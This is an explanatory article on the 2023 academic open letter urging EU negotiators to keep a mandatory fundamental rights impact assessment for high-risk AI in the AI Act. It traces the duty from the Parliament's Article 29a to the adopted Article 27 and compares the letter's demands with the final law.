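# The Brussels Privacy Hub's 2023 open letter for fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act

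## The Parliament's draft that the letter set out to defend

On 12 September 2023 the Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, published an open letter about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the EU institutions were still negotiating. More than 150 academics had signed it by the end of that month. They asked the negotiators to keep and strengthen a duty that was then only in the European Parliament's draft. Before using a high-risk AI system, an organisation would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which examines how that use may affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment or access to a court. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, with a narrower FRIA than the Parliament had wanted.

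### Risk levels, providers and deployers

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal graded uses of AI by risk. The highest level covered practices that the Commission wanted to ban as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights, according to the European Parliament's summary. At the low-risk end, for example, the proposal left spam filters alone and required chatbots to meet only minimum transparency obligations (Pingen, 2021).

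Most of the Act concerns high-risk AI systems, which face the strictest requirements short of a ban. They may go on the market only after a conformity assessment, a check that they meet those requirements. The FRIA is relevant to high-risk systems with uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits.

The Act divides responsibility for such a system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank, a hospital or a city council. The Commission called this organisation the "user", and a Council working paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), reproduces the definition. The Parliament changed the word to "deployer",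 which is less likely to suggest the person at the screen, and the final law kept the change.

The Commission gave providers nearly all of the duties. Article 29 of its proposal required users to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and ensure that any input data they controlled were relevant. It did not require a FRIA. EDRi (2022), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that providers cannot fully assess a system's impact in contexts they do not control, so users needed duties of their own. EDRi pointed to the Netherlands, where the interior ministry had already developed a human rights impact assessment for algorithms used by public authorities.

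The legal scholar Mantelero (2024) illustrates the objection in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The same decision-support system may work acceptably in a public authority on an ordinary day but badly in a humanitarian emergency, when everyone involved is under stress and poor data and bias do more damage. A check of the software alone would miss this difference, because the software is the same in both cases.

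### How a FRIA differs from a data protection impact assessment

EU law already had a similar assessment. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. According to Mantelero, the two assessments work in much the same way. Both are done beforehand, consider risk from the perspective of the person whose rights are at stake, need repeating as circumstances change, and depend on expert judgement.

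A data protection impact assessment starts from the handling of personal data, whereas a fundamental rights impact assessment has to consider every fundamental right that the use of a system might affect. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) states that earlier impact assessments, whether on the environment, data protection, gender or disability, each dealt with one right or a group of related rights, and that no settled method exists for reviewing all rights together.

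During the drafting of the Act, some argued that the FRIA was superfluous because Article 35 of the GDPR already refers to "rights and freedoms", not only data protection. The wording gives this argument some support, but Mantelero replies that DPIAs are narrower in practice. Organisations that use a DPIA to examine discrimination, for example, tend to justify their decision in data protection categories, which hides their reasoning about discrimination. DPIAs also give other rights little attention and seldom analyse them well. Mantelero's reply depends mainly on this second claim, which draws on earlier work with Maria Samantha Esposito. If the claim is right, the wording of Article 35 had not led organisations to assess other rights properly in the years since the GDPR took effect.

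### From the Commission's proposal to the vote of June 2023

Fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) had support in the Parliament a year before the vote. On 30 June 2022, two committees debated some 3,000 amendments to the Commission's proposal. Brando Benifei, one of the two co-rapporteurs steering the file, called the FRIA "a crucial point that is missing", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. His group, the Socialists and Democrats, wanted the assessment before any use of a high-risk system, and several other political groups agreed. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact* reported that by 11 January 2023 the co-rapporteurs were discussing compromise wording that mentioned geographical scope, risks to specific groups and environmental impact. SCL's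 *MEP committees adopt draft negotiating mandate for AI Act* (2023) records that the committees adopted a draft negotiating mandate in May.

The full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the vote. Members voted on the whole package of amendments, including bans on several kinds of biometric surveillance and new rules for generative AI, so the result is weak evidence of how many cared about the FRIA in particular.

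Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, credit the new duty to "extensive pressure from civil society". They wrote for a digital rights organisation that had itself campaigned for a rights-based approach, so they may overstate civil society's role. But others had asked for a FRIA before the academics signed their letter in September.

The Council of the EU, which is made up of member states' governments, included no FRIA in its position, known as a general approach, which it adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022. The text put before ministers, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added to users' duties. They had to assign human oversight to competent, trained people and keep logs for at least six months, and most public authorities had to register their use of high-risk systems. On impact assessment, the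 Council kept the Commission's single sentence, which required users to draw on the provider's information when they carried out a DPIA.

The Parliament and the Council must agree on one text before an EU law can pass. They usually do this in trilogues, which are closed negotiations with the Commission. The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on 14 June 2023, directly after the Parliament's vote. Of the three institutions, only the Parliament backed the FRIA at that point.

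### What Article 29a required

The Parliament had put the duty in a new Article 29a, whose full wording is in the official text of the amendments (European Parliament, 2024). It applied to deployers of systems that were high-risk under Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The one exception was area 2 of that annex, critical infrastructure, which includes systems for running the supply of water, gas and electricity. The duty applied equally to public and private deployers. A bank scoring loan applicants, an employer sifting job applications and a city council checking benefit claims would all have had to make the assessment.

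This scope had a gap, because under the Parliament's version of Article 6 an Annex III system counted as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, and the provider made that judgement first. Ceraulo and Reis note that a provider who considered its system safe had to notify the authority, which could object and penalise a wrong classification. In *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, Pop still saw a possible loophole. A provider who successfully argued that its system posed no significant risk would also release every deployer of that system from the FRIA.

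A deployer had to assess the system's impact "in the specific context of use", before putting it into use, and to cover at least the following:

- the purpose for which it would use the system;
- the geographic area and the period of use;
- the categories of people and groups whom the use was likely to affect;
- verification that the use complied with EU and national law on fundamental rights;
- the reasonably foreseeable impact on fundamental rights;
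- specific risks of harm to marginalised people or vulnerable groups;
- the reasonably foreseeable adverse impact on the environment;
- a detailed plan for mitigating the harms and the negative impact on fundamental rights;
- the governance system, including human oversight, complaint-handling and redress.

The separate entry for vulnerable groups matters because an overall assessment can obscure harm to them. For example, a benefits system might treat most claimants correctly and still fail those with no fixed address. Mantelero counts such vulnerabilities among the issues that a provider cannot foresee at a general level and that only the organisation using the system can address.

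A deployer that could not identify a detailed mitigation plan, one of the assessment's nine entries, had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority without undue delay. The authority then had to take this information into account when investigating systems that presented a risk. The assessment was therefore a condition of use, but the decision stayed with the deployer because no authority had to approve the plan before the system was put into use.

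The duty applied to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer could draw on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment, so a hospital group would not have had to start afresh at each site. If the deployer later considered the listed criteria no longer met, it had to conduct a new assessment.

During the assessment, the deployer had to notify the national supervisory authority and relevant stakeholders. It also had to involve, "to best extent possible", representatives of the people likely to be affected, including equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, trade unions and employers' organisations, and data protection agencies. These bodies had six weeks to respond. Mantelero considers this closer to consultation than to participation, and adds that the article did not specify how much information the stakeholders would receive. The article also did not oblige the deployer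 to answer them.

Small and medium-sized enterprises were exempt from this step, though they could follow it voluntarily. The exemption covered only this step, so a small recruitment agency would still have had to assess its software and draw up a mitigation plan, and could not have used the software without one. Public authorities could also skip the consultation in the situations covered by Article 47(1), which allowed systems to be used before their conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security.

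Of the deployers that had to carry out a FRIA, only public authorities and certain undertakings specified in the Act's article on registration had to publish a summary of the results, as part of registering their use of the system. Where the GDPR also required a DPIA, the deployer had to conduct the two assessments in conjunction, and the DPIA was to be "published as an addendum". The Parliament's amended Article 29 called for publication of a summary of the DPIA, while Article 29a seemed to call for the whole document. Article 29a also did not explain what a private company should attach the addendum to if it had no FRIA summary to publish.

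### Objections to the draft, and the Council's terms

Mantelero, who regrets that the final law is less detailed, finds that even the Parliament's text "did not outline the key parameters for assessment". Article 29a listed the subjects that a deployer had to write about, but gave no guidance on how to judge the severity of an impact, how to weigh a grave but unlikely harm against a slight and common one, or when a mitigation plan was good enough. The last omission affected the ban on use, which depended entirely on whether the deployer could identify a plan. A careful deployer might conclude that it had none and give up a system that a careless deployer would use after writing a page of assurances.

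Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* describes the FRIA as one of the most significant and burdensome duties that the Parliament placed on deployers, and warns that many organisations may lack the skills to understand a system's risks and relate them to different rights. The missing parameters made this problem worse, because organisations without expertise most need to know what to measure. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the Act, calling for a fundamental rights risk assessment for all AI systems within its scope, not only the high-risk ones.

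By July 2023 the Council was considering whether to accept some form of FRIA. In a note to the member states on 10 July, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the new Spanish presidency confirmed that the Council's position contained no such duty and asked governments whether they would accept one to help reach a wider compromise. The presidency's terms would have removed much of Article 29a. Only public sector users would make the assessment, and only for aspects that other legal obligations, such as the DPIA, did not already cover. Where the Act gave a task to the provider, the user would only check that the provider had done it and focus on the remaining risks. The six-week consultation would become voluntary or be dropped.

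The presidency hoped to settle the main elements at the second trilogue on 18 July and leave the drafting for later. Under the presidency's terms, an ordinary private bank or employer would not have had to carry out a FRIA. The city council would still have had to do one, but without having to consult the people whose benefits were at stake.

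## The letter: its authors, signatories, demands and reasons

Two months after the Spanish presidency circulated its terms, three researchers launched the appeal to keep the Parliament's version. The Brussels Privacy Hub's announcement names them as Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani. Malgieri was co-director of the Hub and an associate professor at Leiden University, where he did research at the eLaw Center, according to the CPDP conference programme *How to operationalise fundamental rights protections in the AI Act*. Mantelero, a legal scholar from the Polytechnic University of Turin, later analysed the FRIA in the final Act. Tiani worked at the Hub.

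They feared that the trilogue would weaken the Parliament's text. The presidency's July note shows that they had reason to, though the letter mentions only "proposed revisions".

### Who signed

The organisers announced the appeal with over 100 signatures and kept collecting more for at least two weeks. Chatterjee (2023), in *EU AI Act*, reported over 110 on 14 September, and Werner (2023), in *Brussels Privacy Hub and Over 100 Academics Sign Appeal*, reported over 130 a day later. The total had passed 150 by 27 September, according to *AI*, a report by the Italian news agency ANSA. The same figure appears in *Director of dpialab Professor Niels van Dijk signs letter*, a notice from d.pia.Lab, a Brussels laboratory that studies privacy impact assessments.

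The Italian outlet Agenda Digitale published the letter in Italian with a list of 104 signatories. The list is probably an early one, because that number fits the count at launch and van Dijk's name is missing.

Of the 104 people who signed, 22 worked in the Netherlands, 14 in Italy and 12 in the United Kingdom, going by the affiliation each listed first. The rest worked in 16 other countries, with five in the United States and one in Australia. Roughly three quarters were legal scholars, among them Mireille Hildebrandt in Brussels, Lee Bygrave in Oslo and Margot Kaminski in Colorado. Most of the others were computer scientists, philosophers or social scientists. The best known outside universities was probably Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The list is good evidence of what European technology lawyers wanted, but much weaker evidence of opinion among the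 engineers who build such systems. It includes hardly any of the organisations that would have to carry out the assessments.

### The four pillars

The signatories addressed the representatives of the Council, the Commission and the Parliament in the trilogue. They asked them to adopt and strengthen the Parliament's provision on a mandatory FRIA "for both public and private institutions using AI technologies", in the English wording that ANSA quotes. They then listed four pillars on which a sound assessment should rest:

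- clear parameters for judging how AI affects fundamental rights;
- transparency about the results, through meaningful public summaries;
- participation of the end users affected, especially vulnerable ones;
- involvement of independent public authorities in the assessment, in auditing, or in both.

They wanted clear parameters partly for business reasons. If national supervisory authorities applied the FRIA through a clear and consistent framework, companies could easily understand how to comply and foresee the consequences of a breach, which would save them time and money. When the three organisers argued for the FRIA at the European Parliament in late October, Mantelero added the political argument that general principles with little detail leave room for those who want to weaken them and create uncertainty for those who want to apply them (Jean Monnet Chair in Mediterranean Digital Societies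 and Law, *The JMC contributes to the regulatory debate on AI*, 2023).

The letter contains no parameters, the same gap Mantelero found in Article 29a. The signatories promised a more detailed report "in the coming days" on how best to regulate these assessments, but there is no sign that it ever appeared. The October event was the closest thing to a follow-up that autumn. Mantelero's article, which offers elements for a model template, came out the next year under his name alone.

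Some of the letter's reasoning was already written down in *The AI Act* (Mantelero, 2025), a book chapter whose online sources date from before September 2023. The chapter calls for better criteria, a framework that combines the Act's various assessments, and expert evaluation together with the participation of those whose rights are at stake. Unlike the letter, it also warns lawmakers against leaving the method to standard-setting bodies, which lack the right profile to deal with fundamental rights.

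The signatories asked for more transparency than the Parliament did. Article 29a required only public authorities and certain undertakings to publish a summary. The letter does not limit the requirement this way, and the signatories insisted on covering private organisations, so it most naturally means that a bank would have to publish a summary too. They asked for summaries rather than full assessments. A summary lets the deployer decide what to disclose, which is presumably why they wanted it to be "meaningful".

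The demand for participation uses the term "end user" awkwardly, since it normally means someone who operates a system, and a person whose benefit claim an algorithm scores does not operate it. The rest of the letter makes it clearer that the signatories wanted civil society organisations, experts, universities and marginalised communities to take part, because their involvement would enrich the assessment and make the rules on AI more legitimate. The signatories did not specify whether the deployer had to respond to what it heard or how long a consultation should last, whereas Article 29a set a period of six weeks.

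The texts differ on whether the authorities had to be independent. ANSA's quotation from the letter, the Hub's announcement and the d.pia.Lab notice all have "independent public authorities", while the Italian version has only "public authorities". The difference could matter because a ministry is a public authority but a poor check on an agency that reports to it. However, the next paragraph of the Italian version refers to independent national supervisory authorities, so the missing word looks like a translation slip, and the demand was for independent authorities.

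The signatories left open what those authorities should do. The phrase "and/or" would allow them either to take part in the assessment before a system is used or to audit it afterwards. An authority can prevent a harm if it reviews the mitigation plan beforehand, but if it audits a year later, it can mostly only establish that the harm happened.

### Private companies, providers and the scope of the duty

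The signatories also defended applying Article 29a to private deployers, the feature the Council most wanted to remove. They argued that all organisations should be accountable for the risks of their systems, especially because companies that develop or use AI can have an enormous effect on people's rights. They added that a common duty would create a level playing field, prevent undue concentrations of power and encourage responsible use of AI in all sectors.

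The accountability argument is the strongest of these, because a rejected applicant suffers much the same harm whether the employer is a city council or a supermarket. The claim about concentrations of power is harder to follow. The letter does not explain how an impact assessment would prevent them, and a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

The signatories also wanted to divide the work. A provider would make a general assessment of its product, considering all its potential uses. The deployer would then add an analysis of the effect on fundamental rights in its own setting. The signatories based this on a principle, which they described as generally accepted in the legal theory of risk, that each party should bear a burden in proportion to the risk it introduces and its power to manage that risk. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications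 can test whether the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but it cannot know whether a particular employer will let a recruiter overrule the ranking.

The signatories asked for a FRIA only for high-risk AI, which was less than the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for. They wanted the negotiators to adopt the Parliament's provision, which the Hub described in its announcement as limited to high-risk AI. Later in the letter they describe the assessment as focusing on the varied effects that high-risk systems can have, and Werner understood the appeal in the same way. Chatterjree reported that the academics wanted a FRIA for all AI systems. The opening request gives this reading some support, because it refers to institutions using AI technologies without limiting them to high-risk systems. The word "strengthen" could also cover a wider scope, but no passage asks for one.

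### Did the FRIA duplicate the data protection impact assessment?

The main objection was that organisations already had to do this work under the GDPR. The signatories replied briefly that existing assessments under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, were more limited and specific, and that the FRIA would complement them. They also asked for coordination between these duties and considered the Parliament's version coherent for an organisation that had to carry out both a DPIA and a FRIA. Their reply answers the complaint about duplicated work but does little to refute the stronger claim that a DPIA is enough by itself.

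A legal opinion from the previous month, *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), addressed that claim at length. Lawrence-Archer wrote it for AWO, a European law agency, whose client was the campaigning organisation Avaaz. Avaaz used the opinion in *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI* (2023) to argue for the FRIA. The opinion is therefore advocacy, but readers can inspect its reasoning.

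Lawrence-Archer starts from the fact that the GDPR requires a DPIA only where an organisation processes personal data. An AI system can harm people without doing so. The opinion gives four invented examples:

- a navigation service sends drivers through quiet residential streets, where pollution and accidents increase;
- police use anonymised crime statistics to allocate patrols, and over-police minority neighbourhoods;
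- a railway raises fares at busy times, to the disadvantage of people who live far from work and cannot work from home;
- a border agency predicts where unseaworthy boats will appear, and sends no patrol to some that need rescue.

The principle is sound, but the examples vary in quality. Route advice and rail fares are not obviously among the uses in Annex III, and Article 29a exempted critical infrastructure, so the Parliament's FRIA might not have covered them either. The police and border examples are better because the annex covers law enforcement and border control.

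The two duties also have different triggers. A DPIA is required when the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, whereas the FRIA would be required when the system is classified as high-risk. Lawrence-Archer gives the example of software that schedules job interviews. The AI Act would treat it as high-risk because it is used in recruitment, but setting appointment times would probably not require a DPIA. An opponent of the FRIA could use the same example to argue that a full fundamental rights assessment of software that carries so little risk is the kind of paperwork companies were complaining about.

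Even when an organisation carries out a DPIA, the assessment may look mainly at data security. Mantelero makes a similar claim about practice, and Lawrence-Archer supports it with official guidance from three countries. The French authority illustrates risk with a competitor bribing an employee for access to files. Dutch government guidance concentrates on preventing privacy breaches. The Irish authority's examples include improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by a biased algorithm. However, European guidance from 2017 states that the "rights and freedoms" in the GDPR may include free speech, freedom of movement and protection from discrimination.

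Lawrence-Archer acknowledges that this evidence is not conclusive, because organisations rarely publish their DPIAs and regulators or courts rarely examine the contents. Guidance from three countries shows what organisations are told to look for, not what their DPIAs contain. The opinion also cites an earlier book by Mantelero on this point, so the opinion and Mantelero are not fully independent sources.

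The comparison of consequences is better supported, since it depends only on the wording of the two texts. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the supervisory authority, which then decides whether to intervene. Article 29a required the deployer itself to refrain from using the system. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and does not require them to publish the assessment. These differences would remain even if a DPIA assessed every fundamental right thoroughly.

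Opponents had also pointed to Article 9 of the AI Act, which required providers to run a risk management system, and Articles 61 to 63, which dealt with monitoring and reporting once a system was on the market. Lawrence-Archer replies that monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harm, and that providers cannot see enough of the context. Someone may use a program that writes convincing text to help with a wedding speech, while a clinic may use it to cut costs by having it talk to a person in a mental health crisis, and only the clinic knows about that second use.

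The signatories wanted providers to consider all potential uses of a product, but Lawrence-Archer's opinion calls it "completely unrealistic" to expect providers of general-purpose systems to predict all the ways in which different deployers might affect people's rights. The signatories' division of labour works best for a product with a narrow purpose, such as credit scoring, where the provider can list the likely uses. For a general text generator, the deployer would have to do most of the work.

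Mantelero later specified, in a comment published by the Polytechnic University of Turin, that the two assessments overlap only when the AI system processes personal data and the organisation responsible for that data is also the deployer. In those cases, much of the factual description would be the same, and Lawrence-Archer and the signatories both favoured coordinating the work. The case for a separate FRIA therefore requires only that the DPIA leave out some systems, rights or consequences. The opinion establishes that it leaves out at least some systems and some consequences.

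The Council made a different argument about duplication. According to Wolters Kluwer, by November 2023 it was offering three options for the FRIA. One kept the Parliament's approach but limited it to matters the Act did not already cover, another had deployers submit information through a template such as an online form, and the third made the assessment part of the other requirements for high-risk systems. All three applied only to public authorities, since the Council reasoned that private companies would face similar obligations under a forthcoming due diligence directive. The signatories' call for equal treatment of public and private deployers is a reason to cover companies, but they did not discuss that directive.

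### The cost to companies

According to Wolters Kluwer, critics and the Council also argued that the extra burden could deter companies from using AI in Europe and so stifle competition and innovation. The signatories answered that clear rules would lower the cost of compliance and that the provider would share the work. Avaaz added that a deployer's assessment need only build on what the provider had done. It was also willing to limit the duty to the "highest risk" uses, such as medicine, policing and border control, a concession that is not in the letter.

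Avaaz also expected companies to save money by avoiding lawsuits and damage to their reputation. It quoted a group of investors with €1.55 trillion in assets who had told the Commission that human rights impact assessments would reduce exposure to liability. Mantelero similarly argued in a later comment that people keep their rights whether or not a FRIA is compulsory, so an organisation that skips the assessment may have to pay for compensation and redesign later.

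The AWO opinion, perhaps unintentionally, reveals a problem with this argument. Lawrence-Archer defends prevention on the ground that people struggle to get redress for violations of their fundamental rights. If so, many organisations will never face the lawsuits that the FRIA is supposed to save them from. The assessment may still be worthwhile, but it would mostly benefit the people affected, while the burden would fall on the deployer. That is a good reason to make the assessment a legal duty, but it doesn't suggest that companies would welcome one.

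In September 2023 Avaaz polled 800 people in Spain who worked for small and medium-sized businesses. About 85% agreed that the law should require every company to assess the effect on human rights before using high-risk AI, and only 12.7% saw no benefit in such an assessment. But only a third of the businesses were using or developing AI at the time, and the employees who approved of the duty would not necessarily have to pay for it. Almost half of those who supported the assessments wanted help from the Commission or a regulator when they started. Neither Avaaz nor the academics estimated what a FRIA would cost, which was the central factual question in this part of the dispute.

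### Other appeals that autumn

The academics joined a campaign that already involved many organisations. On 7 September, five days before their letter, over 115 civil society organisations published EDRi's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole and protect human rights* (2023). The organisations wanted to remove a loophole in the classification of high-risk systems that could also have exempted deployers from the FRIA. The academics did not raise this problem.

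Other organisations asked for more than the academics did. Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights* called on the EU institutions to oblige all public and private deployers to conduct and publish a FRIA before each deployment of a high-risk system. The academics had asked only for public summaries, and Article 29a applied only to the first use.

Three European civil liberties groups drafted a letter on AI and the rule of law, which more than 60 organisations issued at the end of September, according to European Civic Forum's *JOINT LETTER* (2023). The copy published by Amnesty International (2023) calls for public authorities, including law enforcement, to carry out and publish FRIAs. In October, before the trilogue on the 24th, Access Now, EDRi and ten other groups wrote to the Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache. They urged the Parliament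 to stand firm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023).

In November, Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, also warned that a weaker FRIA would make it harder to enforce equality and other fundamental rights. They pointed out that the law enforces the right to non-discrimination against the organisation that uses a system. An equality body investigating a rejected job application would turn to the employer, and without a FRIA the employer might have no record of having considered discrimination.

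## Article 27 measured against the letter's demands

The second trilogue, on 18 July 2023, ended without a deal on the FRIA, so the question was still open when the academics published their letter in September. The negotiators settled it in December, and the result became Article 27 of the Act.

### The FRIA in the autumn negotiations

For most of the autumn the negotiators were busy with subjects other than the FRIA. At the third trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, they argued about which systems should count as high-risk. The FRIA was not among the Spanish presidency's topics for the fourth trilogue, listed in a Council of the EU note of 17 October. After that meeting, the law firm Morgan Lewis' update *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that the FRIA would be part of a "package deal" for 6 December, along with the bans, the law enforcement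 exceptions and the sustainability rules.

During the talks, campaigners already expected some kind of FRIA to survive. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, a progress report by civil society groups, welcomed the institutions' apparent agreement on the principle. It was still unclear whether private deployers would have to publish their assessments and how much affected communities would take part. Both issues also mattered to the academics.

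*AI Act being blunted?*, published by Eurocadres, a trade union body for professionals and managers, reported that the presidency wanted to move the assessment from workplaces to the developers of AI systems. The presidency's July and November notes to governments contain no such plan. Under the notes, deployers would still carry out the assessment, but ordinary private employers would be exempt. Either way, no one would have had to examine how workers' employers used the software, so workers would have lost much the same protection.

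On 15 November Brando Benifei, the Parliament's co-rapporteur, told a privacy congress that the Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. He added that the Parliament wanted an agreement and felt the urgency.

In a Council of the EU note of 24 November, the presidency told governments that "some form" of FRIA was "absolutely necessary" for an overall agreement with the Parliament, and asked them to accept a "light version". Most of the terms dated from July, though notifying the authority of the results would replace the six-week consultation. The main change was that private companies providing "services of general interest", not only public bodies, would have to make the assessment.

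The presidency gave practical reasons, saying it wanted a duty that was easy to comply with and caused no overlap or extra burden. It also described the FRIA as closely linked to the bans and the law enforcement exceptions, and said governments had very little flexibility on the bans. A modest FRIA may therefore have been something the Council could offer in return for concessions there, though the note does not describe such a trade.

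The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. Compared with the November draft, the final article moved some way back toward the Parliament's position. It extended the duty to users of credit-scoring systems and certain insurance systems, and required deployers to describe their internal governance and complaint mechanisms. The negotiators also dropped a definition that would have covered a private company only if national authorities classified its services as being of general interest. In a Council of the EU note of 26 January 2024 presenting the deal to governments, the Belgian presidency still called the FRIA a "light version" that was "relatively easy to comply with".

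Neither presidency mentioned the academics' letter when explaining its position on the FRIA, and no negotiator appears to have cited it in public. Negotiators may still have read it, but the November note gives the need for a deal with the Parliament as the reason for accepting a FRIA, and the presidency had suggested one for the public sector two months before the letter appeared. *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, published by ECNL, a European organisation for civil society law, attributes the new duty to two years of advocacy by ECNL and its partners in the EDRi coalition.

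### What Article 27 requires

The text adopted in 2024, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* reproduces, applies to three groups of deployers:

- bodies governed by public law;
- private entities providing public services;
- deployers of systems that score people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess every Annex III system they use, except in critical infrastructure. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system but not the software it uses to sort job applications. The article covers anyone who uses a credit-scoring system, not only the "banking and insurance service providers" mentioned in the January note, so a furniture chain that scores customers before letting them pay in instalments would also have to assess its system.

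It is harder to say who provides a "public service". Recital 96, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A private hospital treating public patients clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a landlord with a few subsidised flats does. *Fundamental rights impact assessments under the EU AI Act* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024), a law firm's analysis of the provisional text, concluded that working out who was in scope would take "a deep dive".

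Before using the system, the deployer must set out six things:

- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that specific context;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information;
- how it will implement human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
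- the measures to be taken if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Article 27 omits several of the Parliament's entries, including the environmental impact and the check that the use complies with fundamental rights law. It also drops the separate entry on marginalised and vulnerable people, although a deployer should still cover them under the categories of people affected.

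The last element changed the most. Under Article 29a, a deployer without a detailed mitigation plan could not use the system. Article 27 requires measures for when a risk materialises, which could mean no more than a procedure for correcting wrong decisions afterwards. It does not forbid a deployer to use a system after finding a serious risk that it cannot reduce, though other laws may.

As in the Parliament's draft, the duty applies to the first use of a system, and in similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. If any of the six elements changes or goes out of date, the deployer must update the information, whereas Article 29a called for a new assessment.

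After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. The notification includes a completed questionnaire, for which the Commission's AI Office must develop a template, including through an automated tool. The authority may exempt a deployer from notifying it where exceptional reasons, such as public security, justify using a system before its conformity assessment, but the deployer must still assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

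### The demands one by one

The signatories wanted the Act to require fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) from both public and private institutions. Article 27 partly meets this demand, since it covers every public body but only some companies. This is more than the presidency offered in July. The main gap is in employment, where most private employers that use recruitment software need no FRIA.

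Article 27 does not meet the letter's demand for clear parameters. It lists what a deployer must describe but not how to judge it. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it gives no scale for either and no guidance on comparing a small risk to many people with a grave risk to a few. After the December deal, ECNL warned that FRIAs would not be meaningful unless the law specified criteria or required the Commission to develop guidelines in consultation with civil society. Article 27 does neither. A good template could supply some of what is missing, but the article describes the template's purpose as helping deployers to comply "in a simplified manner", not as setting a standard of assessment.

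**Public summaries.** Article 27 does not require deployers to publish anything. Under Article 49 and Annex VIII, however, public authorities and those acting on their behalf must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database. The entry must include summaries of the FRIA's findings and of any DPIA, as Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) explains. Private deployers have no equivalent duty, so a bank must send its results to the market surveillance authority but need not show them to its customers.

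There is a gap in the public sector too. For biometrics, law enforcement, migration and border control, Article 49 moves the registration to a non-public section of the database, and the shorter list of information required there omits the FRIA summary. The public therefore cannot use the database to find out how a police force assessed its crime-prediction software, for example. The Act also does not specify how detailed a summary must be, so it does not guarantee a "meaningful" one. The Act partly meets the demand, mostly where the Parliament's draft had already met it.

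**Participation.** Article 27 does not mention consultation. Recital 96 (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) says that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. A council can therefore comply with Article 27 without consulting anyone, so the demand is not met. This is the signatories' clearest defeat, because the Parliament's draft included a six-week consultation, which they had asked lawmakers to strengthen.

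The signatories wanted independent public authorities to take part in the assessment, audit it, or both. Under Article 27, the market surveillance authority only receives the results. It does not have to approve, comment on or audit them, although it can use them in an investigation. The Act does require market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially. As adopted in 2024, it also gave bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including equality bodies, the power to request documents created under the Act when their work requires it. An equality body investigating a refused loan could therefore request the bank's FRIA, but for a rejected job application there would usually be no FRIA to request.

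The signatories had also hoped that companies would be able to foresee the consequences of a breach. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain listed provisions, but Article 27 is not among them. Each member state decides what penalty, if any, to impose for a missing FRIA. The Act partly meets the demand to involve the authorities.

**Coordination with other assessments.** Where a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment "shall complement" the DPIA. The signatories had considered the Parliament's similar arrangement coherent, so Article 27 meets this demand. The wording left some doubt about whether a deployer could refer to its DPIA or had to repeat its contents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* records that a 2026 amendment changed that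 wording.

The Act partly meets the signatories' demand that the provider assess its product in general and the deployer add an analysis of its own setting. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and Article 13 requires it to pass relevant information to the deployer, who must take that information into account in the FRIA. This is close to what the letter proposed, but the provider considers only the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, not all potential uses, and many deployers do not have to carry out a FRIA.

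| Demand in the letter | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
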